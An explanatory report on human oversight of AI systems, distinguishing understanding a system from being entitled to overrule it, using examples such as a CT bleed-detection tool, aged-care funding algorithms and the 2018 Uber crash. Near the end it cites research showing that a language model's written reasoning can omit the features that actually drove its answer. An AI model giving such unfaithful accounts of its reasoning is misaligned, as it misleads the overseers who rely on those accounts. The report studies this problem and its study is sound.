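# Cognitive and normative human oversight of AI systems: understanding what a system does and having the right to overrule it

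## What is human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist checking what software has marked on a brain scan, a hiring manager deciding whether to trust a computed score for a job applicant, and an air traffic controller rejecting a suggested flight path. Legislators, hospitals and technology companies rely on human oversight to deal with the risks that remain after testing and technical safeguards.

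Published definitions differ mostly in emphasis. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interfaces for overseers, describes oversight broadly as supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for how EU institutions handle personal data, is more specific about interventions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) mentions overriding, suspending or disregarding an output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed definition, developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It describes human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific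 task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it.

In this definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has to choose people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its procedures. A nurse who happens to spot an odd result helps the patient, but this is not deliberate oversight because nobody can count on her spotting the next one. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening can range from correcting a single output to halting the process or retraining the system.

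Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system less likely or less severe. The number of people watching the system, or how often they press a button, is therefore weak evidence of effectiveness. At a minimum, they require a safe handover, in which a human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding level is what they call synergy, in which people correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately. Leaving good outputs alone matters because overriding a correct output can also cause harm.

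### The task and the oversight of the task

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a task, which people may carry out with the help of an AI system, and the oversight of that task. Everyday talk about "having a human involved" conflates the two. Each has its own goal and people, often its own technology, and an organisation around it.

One worked example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans, which are X-ray images of slices of the brain. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. Radiologists review its flags, read the images themselves and write the report that other doctors act on.

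| | The task | The oversight of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find acute bleeding in a head CT scan and give a diagnosis | Correct diagnostic errors and fix faults in the workflow |
| Technology | The AI tool that marks suspect regions and scores them | Software that records diagnoses for audit and flags possible misdiagnoses |
| People | Radiologists and emergency doctors | A senior radiologist who audits decisions; clinical safety officers who watch for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time |
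| Organisation | Clinical protocols, the image archive, rules for using the tool | Time for reviewing outputs, channels between front-line and senior radiologists |

Tools of this kind are already in use. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes how they assist the radiologist who reads a scan and, in some hospitals, move urgent cases up the queue. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested such tools on 3,902 emergency examinations, 176 of which showed a bleed. The tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of these but missed the other 8.

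The tools are also wrong often enough to need watching. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites one product with a sensitivity of 92% (the share of real bleeds it flags) and a specificity of 96% (the share of bleed-free scans it correctly leaves unflagged). If bleeds are as common as in the emergency test, about 45 in every 1,000 scans, the tool flags about 41 of the 45 and misses 4. It also flags about 38 of the 955 scans that show no bleed, so nearly half of its alarms are false despite the high sensitivity and specificity. A radiologist who always accepted the tool's result would repeat those false alarms and miss a bleed every few hundred scans.

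Oversight is a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the tool flags a bright spot that the radiologist recognises as a harmless calcium deposit. She judges that a false diagnosis could lead to needless treatment, decides to override the flag and changes the report. A safety officer follows the same steps more slowly and uses different information. He might see on a dashboard that false alarms have clustered since a software update. The clinical lead then suspends the tool for the affected kind of case and informs the vendor.

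The radiologist in that story both uses the tool to do her job and checks it. Gaube and colleagues allow for this because their framework describes roles, and one person can fill several. An *overseer* is therefore anyone whom an organisation has assigned and prepared to monitor an AI system in use and to intervene, whatever their other duties.

The EU's AI Act has names for the two organisations behind the people in the example. The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* defines a *provider* as the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is the body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Here the provider is the company that sells the tool and the deployer is the hospital. The provider largely determines what an overseer can see and which controls exist,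 while the deployer decides who oversees the tool and how many scans that person has to review in a shift.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight rely heavily on the phrase "human in the loop", which has different meanings in different fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses are used for further training. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give an example of the resulting confusion. People use the phrase both for an annotator whom a learning system keeps asking to label difficult examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

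Baum and Laux propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal test of whether a decision would still be made without the person.

- If no decision can come out, the person is **in the loop**. Their contribution is a necessary part of the process, and they work like a gate: nothing passes until they act.
- If decisions come out anyway, but the person can prevent, change or override them, that person is **on the loop**. They work like a switch on a line that runs by default.

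At level five of a well-known scale of automation, a program carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. If the human falls asleep, only the level-six program acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between these neighbouring levels.

A person's oversight role depends on which process they are overseeing. The radiologist is in the loop for the report, because it doesn't count until she signs it. If the tool also reorders the queue of waiting scans by itself, she is on the loop for the queue, because she can move a scan back up but the order changes whether or not she looks. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and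 on the loop for routing at the same time.

The causal test also shows how someone can be in the loop without overseeing anything. A clerk who must click "approve" before each automated decision takes effect, and who always clicks without reading, is in the loop by definition, because nothing happens without the click. But a device that pressed the button every ten seconds would produce the same decisions. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The clerk meets none of these requirements. By contrast, a safety operator who watches a system closely all day is overseeing it even if nothing goes wrong and she never touches the controls, because she would have corrected a bad output.

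Something close to the clerk's situation occurs in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses "quasi-automation", where a human formally decides but in effect passes on the machine's recommendation. Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their likelihood of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and frequently followed the tool.

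Much of the explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It affects experts as well as novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Repetition probably makes the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) stop paying close attention to what they are permitting after enough requests for permission.

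Some users respond by no longer approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving everything to stepping in when something goes wrong. The change may well be an improvement, though interruption rates alone cannot show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

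Baum and Laux hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. A radiologist who studies each scan carefully before signing surely prevents harm, which is what counts by Gaube and colleagues' measure. Baum and Laux can also count her as an overseer, because they let one person hold two roles. She signs as part of the process and checks the tool as its overseer. They worry that these roles conflict, since someone who has to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to judge it. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. It matters more in practice that, on either view, a required signature is no evidence that anyone has looked.

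### When the correction comes

A person on the loop can act at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three.

*Synchronous* correction happens during the decision, while the output can still be stopped. The radiologist who moves a wrongly demoted scan back to the top of the queue corrects synchronously. The correction need not be immediate. If a hospital held back all of the day's results until someone reviewed them in the evening, the review would still be synchronous, because it came before any result took effect.

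*Asynchronous* correction happens after a decision has been made. A safety officer who reviews last month's logs and finds that the tool misses bleeds on images from a new scanner can have it recalibrated or retrained. This helps future patients, but somebody still has to call last month's patients back in.

In *anticipatory* correction, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do. Gaube and colleagues note that head CT tools can underperform on scans of patients who have had surgery, so a hospital might bar the tool from such scans. Baum and Laux count such a rule as correction only if it applies to a live system in a particular setting and people can revise it as they see how the system behaves. A choice that nobody can revisit is part of the system's design instead. Setting limits in advance is sometimes the only option. No driver can overrule an automatic emergency brake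 as it fires, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The drawback is that whoever sets the limits has to foresee the problem, and will not be present to step in when an unforeseen one arises.

Oversight at any of the three timings depends on the person who does the correcting. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of the seminar behind Gaube and colleagues' framework, lists four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant knowledge, causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A person can easily have one of the first two without the other. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group that, according to the EDPS, had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The radiologist, by contrast, may have full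 authority to override a flag but no way of telling that it is wrong. *Cognitive oversight* means understanding a system, its outputs and its limits well enough to tell when it is wrong. *Normative oversight* means being entitled to judge its outputs against human standards and to overrule them. A hospital therefore has to decide both what each radiologist, auditor and safety officer it appoints must know and what they may do.

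## How does understanding a system differ from being entitled to overrule it?

A person has cognitive oversight of a system if they know enough, or can work out enough, to tell when it is wrong. Normative oversight is the entitlement to judge the system's outputs and overrule them, which depends on a status that a law, a job or a moral claim gives the person. Researchers do not use these labels as standard terms, and their own accounts divide oversight in ways that only partly match.

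Neither kind of oversight implies the other. A radiology department, for example, can easily employ one person who understands an AI system but is not entitled to overrule it, and another who is entitled to overrule it but does not understand it.

### Four people and a missed bleed

Suppose the head CT tool fails to flag a scan that shows a small bleed, and the draft report lists no haemorrhage. Four people at the hospital could see the case.

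| | May overrule the tool | May not overrule the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Can tell that the tool is wrong** | Senior radiologist | Trainee |
| **Cannot tell that the tool is wrong** | Director | Clerk |

The trainee spots the bleed on the images. The hospital lets only qualified radiologists change a report, so she cannot correct it herself. Her understanding still matters a lot, because she can phone a senior colleague, but the patient now depends on that colleague answering and believing her.

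The director has the authority to suspend the tool across the whole hospital, although he has never learned to read a scan and couldn't spot an error in this one. His authority comes from his responsibility for the department and does not depend on skill at reading images.

A senior radiologist who sees a bleed missing from the AI tool's report can correct the report. The clerk who passes reports on to the ward does not see the bleed and is not allowed to change the report, so placing her between the tool and the ward does not protect patients.

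A person may understand, or be entitled to overrule, only part of what a system does. In Gaube and colleagues' worked example, the radiologist reporting a scan may override, ignore or correct the tool's output for that patient. Senior radiologists and safety teams may restrict or suspend the tool, and regulators may withdraw its certification. The people entitled to make the largest interventions may never look at a scan. Understanding varies in the same way. The director might notice on a dashboard that alarms have doubled since an update, and correctly conclude that something has gone wrong. He would then have cognitive oversight of the tool's overall performance, but not of its output for any individual scan.

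Australia's aged-care assessors have been in much the same position as the trainee. They visit older people and fill in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm turns the answers into a level of funded home support. According to papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials called assessment delegates formally decide each person's level, but they must follow the method the rules prescribe. From November 2025, assessors and delegates could override the algorithm's recommendation only for certain short-term services and for residential care. The department told assessors not to override someone's ongoing level of home support, for example by changing it from level 3 to level 4. An assessor could therefore be sure that a level was too low but have no right to change it.

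The department's stated reason was to ensure "consistent and equitable outcomes". This is a serious concern when many assessors make similar decisions, but critics thought it did not justify preventing assessors from overriding the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessors was if they could not override it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that senators voted for a bill to let qualified assessors overturn results that understate a person's needs, and that the industry body Ageing Australia had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These examples suggest that people could recognise errors they were not entitled to correct, though the examples do not show how often the algorithm was wrong.

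### What "normative" can mean

The word "normative" can refer to the entitlement to overrule, to the standards by which someone judges an output, or to the practical power to intervene. Normative oversight, as defined above, is about the entitlement. An overseer usually needs the standards and the power too, but the entitlement can exist without them, and vice versa.

The *entitlement to overrule* is a recognised right, under law, role or morality, to set an output aside. Because the right is recognised, other people have to respect it. When the senior radiologist changes the report, the ward must act on her version rather than the tool's.

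People judge a system's output against standards such as diagnostic accuracy, a professional norm or a rule against discrimination. Someone can know these standards without being entitled to enforce them, as a rejected applicant's lawyer does. Being entitled to overrule the system also doesn't ensure that a person applies the right standards. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a racist whom a university appoints to oversee and correct its admissions system. He makes the results worse by overwriting the system's output whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

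The *power to intervene* is the practical ability to change or stop an output, which requires working controls, enough time and access to the system. Suppose a software update makes the CT tool write its findings straight into the report and locks that field. Hospital policy entitles the senior radiologist to override any finding, but when she sees the missed bleed, she no longer has the power to correct it. Her entitlement still gives her grounds to demand that the hospital unlock the field, but it does not correct tonight's report. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options". Their examples are stop buttons that don't work and workplaces that ignore the overseer's actions by default.

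A lack of time can have the same effect as a locked field. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The employee at the wheel was free to take over at any moment. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time and too late for anyone to use the warning. A driver watching the road might have braked without it, but this driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, so this is not a pure case of entitlement without power.

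An interface can do a lot to preserve a person's power to intervene. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls for information that helps a person decide whether and how to intervene, a clear display of how human and system share control, more than one way to intervene, and a simple way to undo the result. These requirements come from design reasoning, as no empirical study had yet produced such a list. The first requirement shows that a good interface supports understanding as well as the power to intervene.

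A person can also have the power to overrule a system without being entitled to use it. The Australian assessors' software had an override function that they were not supposed to use for ongoing support levels. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes the department's later alternative, which lets assessors reopen an assessment and amend it. Changing the answers may change the result, but an assessor who thinks the answers are accurate and the resulting level is still wrong cannot honestly change them.

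Baum and Laux use "normative" in yet another way. They call human oversight a normative form of being on the loop because a person has to meet certain requirements, such as systematic preparation, to count as an overseer. In this report, normative oversight instead concerns the overseer's rights over the system.

### How established accounts compare

Sterz and colleagues give the most developed account of what an effective overseer needs. It has four conditions, which also appear in Langer and colleagues' seminar report:

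- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation they are deciding on.
- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role requires, which here means reducing risk with due regard for everyone affected.

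Sterz and colleagues hold that someone with epistemic access, causal power and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Epistemic access resembles cognitive oversight but also includes knowing which interventions exist, what they would do and which of their effects would be best. A radiologist who recognises a missed bleed but doesn't know how to correct the tool's entry has cognitive oversight without full epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues add that assessing some risks requires knowledge of social or moral norms. Their condition therefore also includes knowledge of those norms, which this report treats as part of normative oversight.

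Gaube and colleagues' three preconditions for successful monitoring fit cognitive oversight more closely. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Each can fail separately. If the viewing software leaves out the slice that shows the bleed, the information isn't available. A tired radiologist may scroll past the slice, and an inexperienced one may see the bright spot and take it for calcium. A hospital would need better software to address the first failure, shorter shifts for the second and more training for the third.

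Neither account gives entitlement a clear place. For Sterz and colleagues, causal power is a factual ability. In their general definition of oversight, they mention that an overseer "typically" has authority, but authority is not one of their four conditions. Suppose the trainee's login unlocks reports. She sees the bleed, means well and corrects the entry. She meets all four conditions even though she has no right to change the report. That may be the right result if the only question is whether this patient is safer. A hospital also needs to know whether the ward can rely on reports that unauthorised people might have altered. In practice, entitlement is often a source of power, because colleagues tend to ignore or reverse unauthorised corrections.

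Gaube and colleagues treat authority as one part of "oversight capability", along with skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Capability is one of their two preconditions for intervention. The other is feasibility, meaning that a suitable action is available and practical in the circumstances. They explain authority as having been granted "access or permissions", two things that the locked report field example separates. The trainee lacks permission, which requires a change of policy, while the locked-out senior radiologist lacks access, which requires a change of software. Both would score badly on capability even though they need different remedies.

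Cognitive and normative oversight together are not enough to make oversight effective, because neither includes self-control or fitting intentions. An overseer can understand a system, be entitled to overrule it and still let a bad output through because she is exhausted or no longer cares.

There is also some evidence that people's sense of understanding a system is connected to their power over it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This does not show that they actually understood less, but an organisation that takes away an overseer's options might also weaken her sense that she knows what is going on.

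*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a different distinction, between *control*, which is operational and happens before or during a system's operation, and *oversight*, which happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight is meant to detect them, repair the damage or create incentives to avoid them in future. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it triggers some form of control. In the hospital, blocking the tool from scans of patients who have had surgery is control, and auditing last month's reports is oversight.

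This contrast is separate from the one between understanding and entitlement. The person who sets the block and the person who conducts the audit both need to understand the tool, and both need permission to do their jobs. Manheim and Homewood's categories also depend on where someone draws the boundary of the system. In their example, a human inspects the products of an automated production line. The inspector oversees the system from outside if the system is the line alone, but is part of its control if the system includes the inspection. Her understanding and her right to reject products are the same in both cases.

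### Responsibility and explainability

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining how a human and a machine reached a decision and saying who is responsible for it. This may seem to be a conflict between the two forms of oversight. They base their argument on a model from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute.

The model is an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with whatever answer it receives. The program represents the design of the decision process, and the outside source represents the human, whose answers need not be correct or consistent. At each query, the human can also stop the process.

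Some questions make no difference to the result, so the model singles out *real queries*. A query is real if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, not counting the option to stop. The number of real queries gives three kinds of arrangement, which can be illustrated with the CT tool:

| Arrangement | Real queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the human can only stop the process | The tool writes a report, and the radiologist releases or blocks it |
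| Endpoint action | One, at the end; the answer is the output | The tool marks suspect regions, and the radiologist writes the conclusion |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The tool asks about past surgery, then about a bright spot, and adapts its analysis to each answer |

To ask a real query, the machine has to express something about its current state in a form that a human can understand. More queries therefore break one large black box into a chain of smaller ones, which makes the process easier to explain. But the longer chain also makes it harder to say which step caused a harm. If the third arrangement misses a bleed, the cause might be the radiologist's answer about surgery, the way the tool used that answer, or a later question that led her to see the scan differently. A log would record every exchange but not how much each one contributed.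 In the other two arrangements, the human makes one identifiable decision at the end but has little insight into how the machine reached its result.

The definitions in this model are precise, but Chiodo and colleagues argue only informally for the trade-off between explainability and responsibility. They define no measure of either, so they cannot prove that one must fall as the other rises.

The word "unavoidable" also seems too strong. A paper checklist might give one point for each of five symptoms and recommend admission at three points, with one doctor reading the total and deciding. Anyone can follow the calculation, and the doctor clearly made the decision. The trade-off is more plausible for opaque systems, where people learn how the machine works mainly from the questions it asks. Even there, a log can help more than the argument suggests. The machine in the model is deterministic,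 so an investigator could rerun it with one answer changed and see what it would have asked next. But the investigator could not learn how the radiologist would have replied to a question nobody asked her.

Explainability supports cognitive oversight, and the result does not show that understanding and entitlement compete. A radiologist could answer twenty questions from the tool and keep the full right to discard its conclusion. But being responsible for a harm afterwards is different from being entitled to prevent it. Responsibility can be far out of proportion to power, as in the Uber case, where Chiodo and colleagues report that criminal and civil liability fell on the employee and not on the company. They suggest that courts could instead spread liability among everyone who materially increased the risk. British courts did this for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos,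 who could not prove which employer had exposed them to the fatal fibres.

### Does judging an output already require understanding it?

A critic could accept all these definitions and still reject the distinction by arguing that nobody can judge an output without understanding it. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument about law. It holds that an accurate result is not enough to make a legal decision legitimate, because legitimacy depends partly on who has the authority to decide and how they reasoned. Although this seems to defend normative oversight, the paper also requires the overseer to have "epistemic authority", which includes the ability to evaluate whether the system's knowledge is valid. Without that ability, human oversight becomes nominal approval.

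Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as necessary for all oversight. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a bank employee who receives only a credit score may be unable to tell whether it infringes the applicant's rights. Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that if a procedure requires a person only to approve or reject an output, they can comply without understanding the output at all.

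The critic is right that using an entitlement well takes understanding. If the director suspended the tool on a whim, he would be as likely to harm patients as to help them. But a person can hold the entitlement without that understanding. A judge who misreads a defendant's risk score still has the authority to rule, and her ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it.

Many judgments about an output concern something other than its accuracy, such as whether there was permission to produce it. If a patient has refused to let software analyse her scan, and the hospital has agreed to respect such refusals, the hospital's director can have the result deleted without knowing whether it is correct, because even a correct result would have been produced without her permission.

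Other judgments are about aims. Suppose the tool orders the queue to keep the average wait short, but the director wants the sickest patients seen first. He has to understand what the ordering is meant to achieve, but he doesn't have to read a scan. Lumbroso describes overseeing a whole software project this way. AI systems built him a mobile app in a programming language he did not need to read. He knew what the app was for, tested whether people could use it for that, and sent back a screen whose text was too small to read at a glance. He could verify reasons about the app's purpose, but he could only read and challenge reasons about its code, which someone else would have to verify. This is one practitioner's account of his own work, so it shows that such oversight is possible but not how much it catches. He could easily have missed a security flaw that left every feature working.

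Judgments about fairness are harder to separate from understanding. A hiring manager may know that race must not affect an applicant's score and be entitled to reject a score that breaks this rule. But to tell whether a score breaks it, she may need to know which inputs the system uses and whether one of them, such as a postcode, is a proxy for race. Without that knowledge she cannot apply the rule, which is why the critic's point is strongest here.

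The dependence also runs the other way, since nobody can call an output wrong without some standard of what would be right. Flagging a harmless calcium deposit is correct if the hospital asked for a tool that flags every bright spot, but an error if it asked for one that flags only bleeds. The radiologist can see that the spot is calcium, but she has to know what the hospital wanted before she can say whether the tool has failed.

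## How much does an overseer need to understand?

An overseer needs to understand enough to catch the errors her role makes her responsible for. This usually takes much less than knowing how the system works inside. From most to least demanding, she might know the system's internal computation, the reasons for one output, the system's known limits and error patterns, or only whether a given output passes an independent check. More demanding kinds of understanding don't always help her catch more errors, because each kind exposes different ones.

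### Four things an overseer might understand

The *internal computation* is everything that happens between input and output. A head CT tool is typically a neural network, which turns the brightness of each point in a scan into a score using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses two terms from Anders Søgaard for what even experts cannot work out about such networks. Training opacity means experts cannot say how the training data led to the parameters. Inference opacity means they cannot say why, in general, the model gives a certain output for a certain input. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes a kind of opacity that also depends on time, in which the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps of the process soon enough. Even if a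 laboratory worked out over several months how a network detects bleeds, the network would still be opaque to a radiologist who has a few minutes for each scan.

Someone who could follow the computation might discover that the tool responds to the make of the emergency department's scanner, not to blood. Such a tool could do well at that hospital for years and then fail when the hospital bought a new scanner. But even someone who understood the whole computation could not tell from it that a technician had loaded the wrong patient's scan, because the tool would process that scan as it should.

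Asking for the *reasons for one output* is a smaller demand. The CT tool may highlight the region that raised its score, and a language model may write out its reasoning. *Is accuracy enough?*, a paper on AI decision support in clinical neurophysiology, calls this explainability and reserves "transparency" for openness about a system's data, logic and evaluation. If the highlighted region is the edge of the skull, the radiologist can discard the flag at once. She gets much less help with a missed bleed, because the tool has no suspect region to highlight.

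*Known limits and error patterns* come from the system's record. An overseer may know that the tool struggles with scans of patients who have had surgery, or that nearly half of its alarms are false. She then knows where to check more carefully, but not which of today's alarms are false, and the record does not cover a fault that first appeared this morning. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, counts adequate knowledge of a system's capabilities and limitations as one of four components of effective oversight, along with sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention.

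Someone can have this knowledge without being able to do the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations usually choose as overseers either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. A safety officer with oversight training may recognise a familiar failure faster than a radiologist, who is more likely to catch one that nobody has seen before.

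She would do so with an *independent check*, which tests the output without relying on the system that produced it. She can read the scan herself, just as a programmer can run code that an AI system wrote. This takes no knowledge of the system, but a check only catches what it tests for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw the work of AI agents. They tested the code and looked over the results, but none of their checks could have revealed a hidden fault. An overseer therefore has to know the task well enough to recognize what would count as evidence against the output.

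An overseer's ability to check the work also depends on when she sees it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its later commands. An operator who sees every command may miss an important one among hundreds.

### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose someone wants the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051. If they try dividing it by each prime in turn, they find the first one, 83, on the 23rd attempt. Checking the answer takes one multiplication (83 × 97 = 8,051).

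In a 2026 paper in *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Lu and Ding base an approach to oversight on this asymmetry. The AI system carries out the task, and people verify the result, steer the system and substitute something better where necessary. Designers should shape outputs so that people can check and contest them without redoing the task. On this view, an overseer needs an explanation that fits stated criteria and expert understanding, but doesn't need to understand the system's internal computation. Zhu and colleagues call this fit "external reasoning faithfulness" and consider it sufficient for meaningful oversight.

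*AI human oversight*, a practitioner's account of the 2025 preprint *Designing Meaningful Human Oversight in AI* by Zhu and others, gives the example of a chess program that explains that it chose a move to control the centre of the board and put pressure on a knight. A player can judge that reason against established chess principles without seeing the program's calculations. This seems a reasonable way to judge the move, but it is a worse way to predict the next one, because the program may have chosen the move for some other reason that happened to agree with the principles this time.

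Checking an output can also be harder than producing it. *AI human oversight* notes that a system may quickly produce something that a person then spends a long time reviewing for factual errors and bias. With the CT tool, the radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but she can confirm a report of no bleed only by reading the whole scan, which is the original task. Missed bleeds therefore take longer to catch than false alarms, although they are usually the more dangerous error.

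One response is to do some of the checking before the system is used. Engineers can test that a factory robot's arm stays inside its work area, so that nobody has to watch each movement. But they cannot test a diagnostic system on every variation in anatomy and disease. For such systems, according to *AI human oversight*, the preprint proposes giving the doctor material for checking each case, such as a confidence score, highlighted regions and supporting literature.

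### Proofs, diagnoses and parole decisions

Mathematics has the clearest cases in which people can accept a result without understanding how it was reached. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A separate program, the proof checker, tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. In 2026, AI systems proved long-open results in this form. Someone who trusts the checker can accept such a theorem before any human has followed the argument, however opaque the system that found the proof.

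Some understanding is still necessary, because a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone defined "prime" in the formal language so that it covered every odd number, the proof would be trivial, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The checker would accept this as a correct proof, but it would prove a different statement, and only a reader who understood the definition would notice.

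A diagnosis has no such checker because no set of rules can establish from the brightness of a scan that a patient has a bleed. Doctors can use further evidence, such as a repeat scan or the course of the illness, but this evidence can also mislead and may come too late. A probability is even harder to check. If a tool gives a patient a 30% chance of a bleed, neither outcome shows that the figure was wrong.

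In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) take three questions from the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They accept that AI can help with the first two. The third also depends on the patient's values. Two patients correctly diagnosed with the same rare disease could reasonably make different choices about whether to undergo a year of painful treatment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues still regard it as a professional failure to refuse, without justification, a tool that has been shown to reduce errors.

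Parole adds another difficulty. If a risk tool gives a prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending and the parole board keeps him in prison, nobody will ever find out what he would have done if released. Researchers can check whether about 30 in every 100 people with that score go on to reoffend, but their records cover only the people whom boards released. Even a perfect result would validate only the scores, because the board must also weigh the law and the details of the case, which no reoffending statistic can settle.

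### What explanations add

A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be inaccurate, which limits its use to an overseer who has no checker. Lumbroso cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that the stated reasoning can omit the features that drove the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by altering the written reasoning and watching whether the answer changed, which a radiologist reading one finished explanation cannot do. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is altered, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

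Even accurate information about a system's steps may not improve people's judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people verify AI agents' work from a record of the agents' actions. Focusing on the steps gave people useful context but could also justify relying too much on the agent. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and reported more confidence, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Finding errors faster helps an overseer who is short of time, but greater confidence without greater accuracy is a concern.

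Explanations also do little when the system agrees with a mistake that the overseer has already made. Omeljančiuk and colleagues report a finding by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a doctor reaches a wrong conclusion and uncritically accepts the system's agreement. This happens in an estimated 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. Systems that explained their output did not meaningfully reduce false confirmation. This makes sense, because a doctor who already believes the conclusion has little reason to search the system's explanation for faults.

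Better explanations might help by making the output easier to refute. Lumbroso notes that useful explanations compare an output with an alternative. An explanation of why a region was labeled a bleed and not calcium gives the radiologist features to look for on the scan, whereas a general statement that the region looks abnormal does not.

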